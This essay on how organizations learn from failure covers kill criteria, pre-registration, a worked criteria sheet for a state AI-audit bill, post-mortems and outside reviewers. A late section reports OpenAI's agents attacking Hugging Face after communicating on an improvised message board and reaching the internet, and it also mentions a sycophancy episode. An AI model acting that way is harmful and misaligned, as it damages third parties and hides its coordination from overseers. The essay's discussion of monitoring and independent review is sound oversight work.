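Surveys suggest that many members wanted the community to do more in response. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that in December 2022 about half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community's leaders, norms and central organizations. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* adds that satisfaction with the community had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. At that stage, 47% thought the community had responded well and 21% disagreed.

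*Updates on community health survey results* (2024) found that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it had because of FTX, while 26% did not. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than just after the collapse, and 41% thought the movement had a leadership vacuum. People who had left in disgust were less likely to answer, so these figures may understate the damage. They also measure how members felt about their institutions, which can change in either direction whether or not the community learned anything.

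The effective altruism community's dependence on a few very large donors was also hard to change. Wise and colleagues thought a wider range of funders would clearly help but saw no easy way to find them. The same problem could return without any fraud, since Anthropic's employees may become donors to the non-profits that review its safety work. Those non-profits would learn nothing new about Anthropic from a background check. They would need rules about who may evaluate the company while hoping for donations from its employees.

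## Do success and stopping criteria set in advance make organizations update?

A non-profit that may one day review Anthropic while hoping for its employees' donations could write its rules now, before anyone has offered it money. Campaigns can do something similar with kill criteria, which are results, with dates, that a group agrees in advance would be grounds for stopping a project. Kill criteria are supposed to raise *r*, the chance in the earlier example that a group will stop after a bad result, because the group decides when to stop before anyone has spent money or taken a position.

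### Six techniques

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people more responsive to evidence that their investment was failing. The table follows the summary in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix). The last column shows what happened to investment after bad news.

| Technique | What it involved | Effect on investment |
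|---|---|---|
| Thorough decision making | Outlining the advantages and disadvantages of each option | Little or none |
| Minimum targets | Setting levels that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy | Reduced it |
| Threat reduction | Making a bad outcome less threatening, so that people had less to justify | Reduced it |
| Self-diagnosticity | Hearing that one's decisions are a reliable sign of one's ability | Not among those that reduced it |
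| Accountability for process | Expecting to be judged on how one decides | Reduced it |
| Accountability for outcome | Expecting to be judged on how well the first investment turns out | Increased it |

Outlining the pros and cons didn't help, which is surprising because many organizations do this when a project is in trouble. Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need someone to point them to the right parts of a decision. A minimum target does this because people then know which number to look at.

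Pala and colleagues tested a similar idea with business students, who played directors of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a discounting strategy. Each student wrote a paragraph defending the strategy, and on average they invested about €759,000 of a possible €1 million in it. They then learned that it was doing badly. Some also received a list of factors to monitor, and others a diagram of how the factors affected one another. Students with no help then invested €624,000, those with the list €489,000 and those with the diagram €433,000. Only the diagram had a clearly significant effect, and the diagram and list groups did not differ significantly. Even the students without help cut their investment by about €150,000, so the aids seem to have strengthened an existing response.

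The accountability results may not be reliable. FORRT records a failed replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who followed the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect, then tried a stronger manipulation and again found none. They didn't test minimum targets or threat reduction, so their results don't bear on those findings. However, Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people escalated less when they knew beforehand that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know.

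A little evidence from outside the laboratory counts against threat reduction. Barton and colleagues tested two standard pieces of advice in a working organization and found no support for lowering the risk of project failure as a way to reduce escalation. Lowering that risk may not be quite the same as reassuring the people responsible.

Nearly all of this research has a more serious problem. DFG's *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a description of a German research project, points out that quitting was the correct answer in all the previous studies. Researchers counted a remedy as effective whenever people invested less or stopped earlier. A remedy that just made everyone more pessimistic would have counted as effective, even though it would also have led people to abandon good projects.

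### Who should set the limit?

Minimum targets worked less well with managers. In the study of failing new products described earlier, Boulding and his co-authors (1997) asked some managers to commit to a stopping rule of their own, but this helped little. The researchers thought managers found it hard to write an accurate rule for a complex situation. Managers also distorted new information to make the product look more successful than it was.

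A rule from an informed outside source worked better and also reduced the distortion. Giving the decision to someone new helped too, but neither remedy eliminated the problem.

A campaign could set a success criterion that is too easy to meet. For example, its director might promise to stop unless lawmakers are warm in meetings. Lawmakers are usually warm whether or not they are convinced, so nearly every campaign would pass. The director might have chosen that target sincerely, but an outsider who had seen other campaigns would know how rarely anyone fails it.

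Self-imposed limits may be weakest when there is a rival. *Competitive escalation and interventions* (2018) describes three experiments with 1,229 people, which used games such as the dollar auction. In that game the two highest bidders both pay, so the one who is losing always has a reason to bid a little more. Setting a limit beforehand did not work in these experiments, although it had worked in ordinary escalation experiments. Experience of such a contest did help, and so did learning what had happened to other people. The proposed explanation is that calm people can't anticipate how they will feel once they are competing. An AI laboratory that writes a safety limit before a race begins could easily make the same mistake.

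### What happened when heart researchers had to name their outcome

The experiments test whether people stop, while the evidence from medicine is about whether naming a criterion in advance changes what people report.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, but all 25 later trials had, which required the researchers to declare their primary outcome (the main result by which to judge the treatment) before they knew the answer.

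| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who don't declare an outcome in advance can measure many things and emphasize whichever one shows a benefit. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one measure, the chance that it appears to affect at least one of ten independent measures is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If those researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, their success rate might have looked much like that of the older trials.

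Registration is probably only part of the explanation. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternatives. Later trials were no more likely to compare the new drug with an existing treatment, and most had some support from industry, which should have made positive results more likely. But new cardiovascular drugs had become scarcer. If the easy discoveries had already been made, more trials would have failed with or without registration.

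Psychology shows a similar gap. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports have a lower rate because they involve less selective publication and fewer false positives. Researchers may also choose this format for ideas they are less sure of, which would widen the gap even if no one behaved badly.

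### What doesn't carry over to advocacy

Even an honestly reported result from a campaign for a state law will usually be much weaker evidence than the result of a heart trial. The trial can compare hundreds of patients who received a drug with hundreds who didn't, while the campaign has one legislature, no control group, and opponents who will change their tactics in response to it.

Journals and funders can also require registration, and readers can compare the published paper with the registered plan. A campaign group publishes its own annual report, so no one else can refuse to publish it for leaving out a target the group set at the start of the year.

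The biggest difference is that registration changed what researchers reported, while stopping criteria are meant to change what an organization does. A group could register its criteria, honestly report that it had missed them, and carry on. I think the evidence from science gives a fairly strong reason to write outcomes down in advance, but only a weak reason to expect that doing so will make anyone stop.

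Stopping early can also mean learning less. PREVENT, a trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, tested a treatment for recurrent blood clots and ended early because the treatment was working. Longer follow-up might have shown whether the treatment also saved lives. A campaign that stops in April similarly misses whatever it would have learned in June.

### Who grades themselves now?

Open Philanthropy's dated predictions about its grants are the best-documented case of a funder setting something like success criteria in advance. By March 2022, it had scored only a little over half of the predictions that were ready to score. It expected to score many of the overdue ones when the grants came up for renewal. Scores are most useful at that point, but the person scoring is also most likely to want a particular result.

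Its forecasters were better at calibration than at resolution, which is the ability to tell the grants that would succeed from those that wouldn't. Someone who gives every grant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half succeed, but a funder couldn't use those forecasts to decide which grants to end. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. Prieto presents the forecasts as a way to learn and make better decisions, which is a weaker commitment than a rule that ends a grant at a certain score.

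Some charities close programmes when the results disappoint. Evidence Action, which tests anti-poverty programmes before expanding them, ended No Lean Season in 2019. The programme lent money to poor rural households in Bangladesh so that someone could travel to find work between harvests. Earlier trials had been encouraging, but a larger one found that offering the loans didn't lead more people to travel. Difficulties with a local partner also contributed to the decision, but the trial result was hard to dismiss because the programme couldn't work unless people travelled.

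In 2026 the AI Futures Project also graded its own forecasts, scoring the early predictions in AI 2027, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. Such grading can correct a belief about how fast AI is moving, but an organization must still decide which campaign or research programme to end if the belief was wrong.

AI policy groups seem to be further behind. ControlAI, MIRI and the organizers of the pause letter are not known to have published criteria for when they would end their campaigns. ControlAI advises demanding much more evidence before giving up a core message, but its advice doesn't specify how much would be enough. A group might have criteria and keep them private for good reasons.

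### A criteria sheet for a state AI bill

Suppose a group is about to campaign for a bill that would require outside audits for developers of the most capable AI models. The group considers the campaign sound if it could win a worthwhile law within two legislative sessions. In January, before spending anything, the group is 60% confident that the campaign is sound (odds of 1.5 to 1). All the numbers are invented.

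| Result | Deadline | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | If it happens, multiply odds by | If it doesn't, multiply odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill has sponsors from both parties | 1 March | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| At least four of ten undecided legislators, named in January, publicly back it | 30 April | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| The first committee passes it with the audit requirement intact | 30 June | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.46 |

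The rest of the sheet says what the group will do with these results.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When does the campaign stop? | When confidence falls below 37.5%, the break-even point from the earlier example |
| Who scores the results? | Someone outside the campaign team, using public records |
| Who decides? | Two board members who didn't propose the campaign, within two weeks of each deadline |
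| What if a result is unclear? | It counts as missed |
| What happens to staff? | They keep their jobs for at least six months and move to other work |
| What can change the sheet? | An event on a list made in January, such as a federal law that overrides state AI rules |
| When can it change? | Only before the affected result is known, with the old version kept |
| When has the campaign succeeded? | When the governor signs the bill with the audit requirement intact |

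Suppose the group finds sponsors from both parties. Its odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67% confidence. In April only two of the ten named legislators have backed the bill, and confidence falls to 50%. The committee then rejects the bill, confidence falls to 32%, and the campaign stops. If the group had missed the first two targets, its confidence would have fallen to 27% by the end of April, and the campaign would have stopped then.

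If the group had met both earlier targets, a defeat in committee would still leave it 73% confident, and it should try again the following year. With these numbers, the group stops only if it misses the second target and at least one of the others. Working this out in January helps because staff will remember "we stop if we miss these two" much more easily than a set of multipliers.

This rule would stop about 63% of unsound campaigns and 18% of sound ones. In the units used earlier, a group that always continued would gain 3.6 on average, and one that followed the sheet would gain about 4.1. Preparing the sheet uses up some of this modest improvement. The improvement would be larger if the group were less confident at the start or could find a more informative second target.

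The calculation treats the three results as independent evidence, but a bill that has won over undecided legislators is more likely to pass its committee whether or not the campaign is sound. A careful group would estimate the chances in each row given the results in the rows above it.

Several rows draw on the experiments. Naming the legislators stops the group from redefining support after counting the signatures, much as declaring a primary outcome does in a trial. The promise about jobs is a form of threat reduction. Boulding's results suggest that the group should also ask an informed outsider to set the targets, or at least check them. A former legislative aide, for example, might know that almost every bill in that state gets sponsors from both parties.

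### Gaming, surprises and opponents

People aim at whatever others measure. Campaign staff who need the support of four legislators by April could offer to drop the audit requirement to get it. An unsound campaign might then have a 50% chance of meeting the target instead of 20%. Meeting it would multiply the odds that the campaign is sound by only 1.2, though the sheet would still list 3. The target in the third row guards against this trick, because the audit requirement has to survive the committee. The group could also avoid rewarding staff for hitting the targets, because the numbers become less useful for making a decision about the campaign once somebody's bonus depends on them.

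Events can also make a sheet obsolete. A group writing one in the spring of 2026 would not have allowed for the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a similar shock makes legislators so keen on AI laws that even an unsound campaign has an 80% chance of winning over four of the ten, and a sound one has a 90% chance. Meeting the target is then hardly any evidence that the campaign is sound (a ratio of 1.125), while missing it is as bad a sign as before. Most groups would think of revising their sheet after a shock that made their target harder to meet, but they should be just as willing to revise it after one that made the target easier.

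A rule about permitted changes will never cover every surprise. A board that discovers something important outside the list shouldn't ignore it, and could depart from the sheet and record why. If a group repeatedly departs from its sheets, always in order to continue, its funders can at least see the pattern.

The risk that opponents will exploit the criteria is a stronger reason for caution than gaming or surprises. If an AI company's lobbyists know that the campaign will end unless four of the ten legislators sign by 30 April, they only need to persuade seven to wait until May. Afterwards, they can tell the next state's legislators that even the bill's supporters gave up on it. The group could avoid the first problem by giving its main funder a dated copy of the sheet and publishing it after the session ends. It would find a private sheet easier to ignore than a public one, but less so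 if the funder has a copy.

The second problem is an audience cost, the bad publicity from stopping, which the group can include in its calculation. The rule stops the campaign about 36% of the time and adds about 0.46 to its expected value. If bad publicity made stopping worse by about 1.3, a group that still followed the rule would gain nothing from it. The group can partly control whether a failed state campaign does that much damage, because it can say from the start that the campaign is a trial.

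### A safety policy is also a stopping rule

Like the sheet, an if-then commitment specifies a result and what the company will do about it. Anthropic's promise to pause was probably the most prominent stopping rule in AI safety until the company removed it.

The research gives several reasons to have expected trouble. Like Boulding's managers, Anthropic wrote its own rule in a complex situation. It was competing with other laboratories, as people competed with each other in the auction experiments. It also judged its own results, and a possible pause of several years made a bad outcome more threatening. None of these experiments studied an AI laboratory, so they can't show that these conditions caused the change.

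A safety policy also has to specify what happens when a test result is unclear. On the sheet, an unclear result counts as missed. Anthropic did something similar when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its models were dangerous. This default can matter more than the threshold itself. If a company has to act only once a model is proven dangerous, and testing takes longer than building the next model, the company will never have to act. Requiring proof that the model is safe means the same slow tests will cause a delay instead.

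An advocacy group can tolerate a rule that stops 18% of sound campaigns, because people can start another campaign, but a laboratory whose rule lets through 37% of dangerous models may not be able to undo the error. The laboratory should therefore accept a higher rate of unnecessary delays than the group would accept for unnecessary stops, and it will need a way to withstand those delays.

### Committing to a test

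If a campaign director says in public, "We will win an audit law," her supporters can hold her to it, which gives her a reason to continue even if the results are bad. If she instead says, "We will find out by June whether this campaign can win an audit law, and we will stop if it can't," they can hold her to that too, and bad results give her a reason to stop.

In the earlier example of audience costs, a group continued after a bad result because stopping would gain it 2.8 but lose it 3 in support. If the group had promised its donors that it would follow the test, and would lose 1 in trust by ignoring the result, stopping would be better by 2.8 − 3 + 1 = 0.8, so it would stop. The same dislike of broken promises that kept the group in the campaign would now help it stop. This works only if the donors care about the promise. Donors who just want the law passed might be relieved to see the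 group break its promise.

A group can also become attached to a test. If the sheet turns out to measure the wrong thing, people who are proud of following their rules may follow them anyway and shut down a good campaign. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) suggests a looser kind of commitment. Most if-then plans specify an action, such as "if we miss the target, we will stop." A person can instead plan to deliberate thoroughly when a critical situation arises, which might lead to decisions that fit what they have learned since making the plan.

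For the campaign, that would mean promising a serious review in June instead of an automatic stop. The board could then consider something left off the sheet, but the director could also use the meeting to argue that the election had distracted everyone. A group that has handled bad news well before can probably rely on a review, but one that has continued after each of three reviews would do better with the automatic stop.

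## Do post-mortems, outside reviewers and new leaders help?

A group that promises a review instead of an automatic stop relies on the reviewers to be honest, and they will often be the people who ran the campaign. The group could improve the review's format, bring in outsiders, or hand the decision to a new leader.

### Eighteen minutes after the exercise

A post-mortem is a written review, after a project or failure, of what happened and what should change. The best evidence is on a shorter exercise, the debrief or after-action review, in which people who have just finished a task discuss how it went and plan what to do differently. The US Army has used these reviews for decades.

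Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. At that size, a typical participant who debriefed would outperform about 75% of those who hadn't, rather than 50%. They call this a 25% improvement, but their percentages match changes in rank, not in output. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79 on various measures of training success.

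These are large effects for a meeting that took 18 minutes on average, but 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. A medical team in a simulator can usually see within minutes whether its patient has recovered, and can try again the same afternoon. People campaigning for a state law may wait a year for a result that they can interpret in several ways. The six samples from real settings still showed an effect of 0.56, which is encouraging. But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli measured how well people did a task, and an organization also needs to know whether debriefs lead people to give up tasks that aren't worth doing.

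It isn't clear that a review needs an outside chair. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size of 0.75 for debriefs with a facilitator and 0.25 for those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that participants led some of the most effective debriefs themselves, using an objective record of their performance.

### Records, owners and candour

A video can show what a medical team did, but a campaign group also needs a record of what it believed, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Tetlock's experts showed it when they misremembered their own forecasts. If a group didn't write down how confident it was in January, a failure in June will make the doubters look wiser than they were, and a success will make the director look wiser. The dated criteria sheet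 in the earlier example would prevent much of this.

A post-mortem should also give each change an owner and a deadline. "The campaign manager will send the board the April count by 2 May" is more useful than "We need to share bad news sooner" because one person has a specific task, and the board will notice if the count doesn't arrive. The debrief studies didn't test this, so it rests mostly on common sense.

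People also need to be able to speak candidly without being punished. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals, in which people who feared punishment were more defensive and shared less. They counted only non-punitive reviews as debriefs, so their averages can't show how well a review works when jobs depend on it. A post-mortem that might close a programme will threaten its staff however kindly the chair runs the meeting, so a promise to move them to other work, like the one on the criteria sheet, should help more.

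### Bankers who inherited their loans

A manager who approved a loan has a reason to keep hoping that the borrower will repay it. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) studied 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted how much a bank set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt it wrote off. Provisions and write-offs didn't predict turnover, so admitting to bad loans doesn't seem to have led banks to replace their managers.

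Staw and his co-authors had predicted this from self-justification theory. The successor did not make the loan, and so can write it off without admitting a mistake of their own.

A bank's board might also replace its managers because it suspects losses that nobody has admitted. Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018), avoids this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Their successors also set aside more for bad loans, so the effect doesn't depend on boards removing poor performers.

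But self-justification may not be the reason. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* emphasizes that a newcomer knows less about the bank's risks and may therefore be cautious. The new executives also cut lending, and their banks' share prices fell. A new leader might also exaggerate the losses, since the predecessor will get the blame and any later recovery will look like the new leader's achievement.

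A successor can therefore correct one error and introduce another. Suppose founders run all 100 of the groups in the first worked example. They always continue after a good result, and stop only 30% of the time after a bad one. The total value is 340 − (0.7 × 140) = 242. Their successors stop 80% of the time after a bad result, but they also drop 20% of the campaigns that had good results, perhaps to make their mark. The total is then (0.8 × 340) − (0.2 × 140) = 244, barely higher than under the founders.

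Lenders can also learn not to report trouble, so that they aren't replaced. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. But some lenders resisted giving a borrower a worse risk rating when the bank might intervene, and committed more to that borrower. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic over its capability thresholds. An organization could reduce this temptation by reviewing every programme on a fixed date, whether or not its managers have reported trouble.

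The bank studies probably overstate how much a new director could help an AI safety group. A banker who inherits a loan has no special attachment to the borrower, but a campaign will usually hire a director who already likes its plan.

### The colleague who means it

Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's plan whether or not they agree with it. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared this with having a colleague who really disagreed. In some groups the other members knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned argument, in some they knew the advocate didn't, and in some they didn't know what the advocate believed. Groups with a real dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions they produced. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to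 think of more support for what they already believed.

One likely reason is that everyone knows a devil's advocate, unlike a real dissenter, will stop disagreeing when the meeting ends. Colleagues can answer a few objections and feel that they have tested the plan.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) likewise found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their view. But a devil's advocate may help when people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds. Escalation fell when members started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier to voice a doubt somebody already had.

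A group that recruits people who share its position may have no dissenter to listen to. As a substitute, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* recommends spending several days writing pages on why one's own decision is wrong and then answering questions about them. The group could also pay an outside critic to do this, as long as the critic really thinks the decision is wrong.

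Another technique is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized. Before a project begins, everyone imagines that it has failed and writes down why. People can raise problems without seeming disloyal, because the exercise assumes the project has failed. In 2010, Klein and two colleagues reported that students who did a premortem on a plan for handling a flu epidemic lost more confidence in the plan than students who critiqued it in other ways. That helps only if they were too confident to begin with, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone later dropped a bad plan. A premortem can still help a group write its stopping criteria, since it produces a list of ways to fail while there is time to watch for them.

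### Publishing one's mistakes

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, has kept a public list of its mistakes for many years. One entry describes how its founders promoted GiveWell on online forums in 2007 without saying who they were. The board demoted Karnofsky and fined him. He was punished for deceiving readers, not for admitting it, so the penalty doesn't conflict with protecting people who speak candidly.

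The careers adviser 80,000 Hours also has a mistakes page, where it says it became too closely associated with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. MacAskill gave Bankman-Fried this advice. Readers kept linking the organization with earning to give after it had begun to recommend other careers to most people. An organization can therefore remain known for a position even when its staff change their minds easily.

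Among groups that work on AI, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents in which outsiders tried to get into its systems. In one, attackers stole a key for running public AI models. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and it described what it did afterwards. The account is useful to other small organizations, but it is fairly easy to admit to being the victim of a crime.

Organizations write their own mistakes pages, so they list only what they are willing to call a mistake. Readers could learn more from old entries than new ones, because they can check whether the organization has since repeated the mistake.

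People whose organization has closed have less to protect, though they still have their own reputations to think about. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on AI risk, closed in April 2024. In its final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote that it hadn't put enough effort into its relationship with its university faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Another institute could act on a lesson that specific, but the people who learned it first-hand no longer had an institute to run.

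### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outsiders investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had debated Habryka about Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also ran its own investigation, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike.

METR had already published its view of what a full investigation would need, summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares this view with the terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

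| What METR thought a full investigation would need | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Complete transcripts of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered their questions |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
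| A judgement on whether the developer's fixes would work | OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the reviewers back twice, the second time because they had said their data was incomplete, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They still had far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

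OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report, except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers could say at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported that it hadn't, apart from what they noted in the text. This safeguard is useful because it lets readers learn of a harmful redaction without seeing the redacted information.

The review gave the public information that OpenAI's own report did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report had almost no quotations of the models' reasoning and nothing about what its employees had been thinking. The second omission matters more for organizational learning, because an internal team had seen a warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the team noticed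 in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. This is probably right, but hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff log 200 odd behaviours in a month and one of them leads to an attack. A reviewer who starts from the attack will find that one and wonder why everyone ignored it. It would be fairer to ask how much work it would have taken to investigate all 200. At half a day each, that is 100 days of work, which may well be worthwhile for a laboratory, but the post-mortem should include this estimate.

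### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that use tools. It found that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

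The new rules are a good response to the failure in May, because they give somebody the authority to act and settle in advance what an unclear result means. But the outsiders deserve little credit for them. OpenAI says their findings were separate from its own investigation, they didn't assess its fixes, and it had strong reasons to improve its security anyway. They also had no mandate to return and check whether the rules worked.

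In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact with METR during the review. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI did not say what the information was (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

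Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company needs to protect its secrets. But the firings could make the next review worse even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can stay safe only by telling reviewers less. OpenAI could limit this damage by publishing rules on what staff may discuss with an outside reviewer.

### Who chooses the reviewer?

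In November, OpenAI announced four longer-term outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that each has different terms. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, far longer than the summer visits, but OpenAI can withhold information and will choose which employees the assessors speak to. OpenAI also says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the restrictions it lists come largely from the companies' own announcements.

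Refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. METR took no fee for the summer investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It also depends on companies giving it access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The charity that commissioned the investigation into its own links with FTX had even more control, and published little beyond the main finding.

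There is good evidence that how outside reviewers are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

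A government could assign and pay AI reviewers in the same way. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because any competent person can repeat a smoke measurement, but few can check a judgement about why an AI agent misbehaved. Many of those few also hope to work with the laboratories again. But a government could settle the reviewer's access and right to publish before an incident happens, when no company yet knows what it will want to hide. Anthropic's policy does a little of this by requiring outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances.

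### Confessing instead of changing

An organization can also get credit for a post-mortem without acting on it. Readers praise an honest admission when it is published, but few ask a year later whether the organization did the tedious work it promised. A post-mortem may even make change less likely if staff feel that they have dealt with a failure by writing about it.

An obvious way to test a promise is to compare it with a later decision. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise. A harder test would come if a model failed a similar check when few people outside the company were paying attention.
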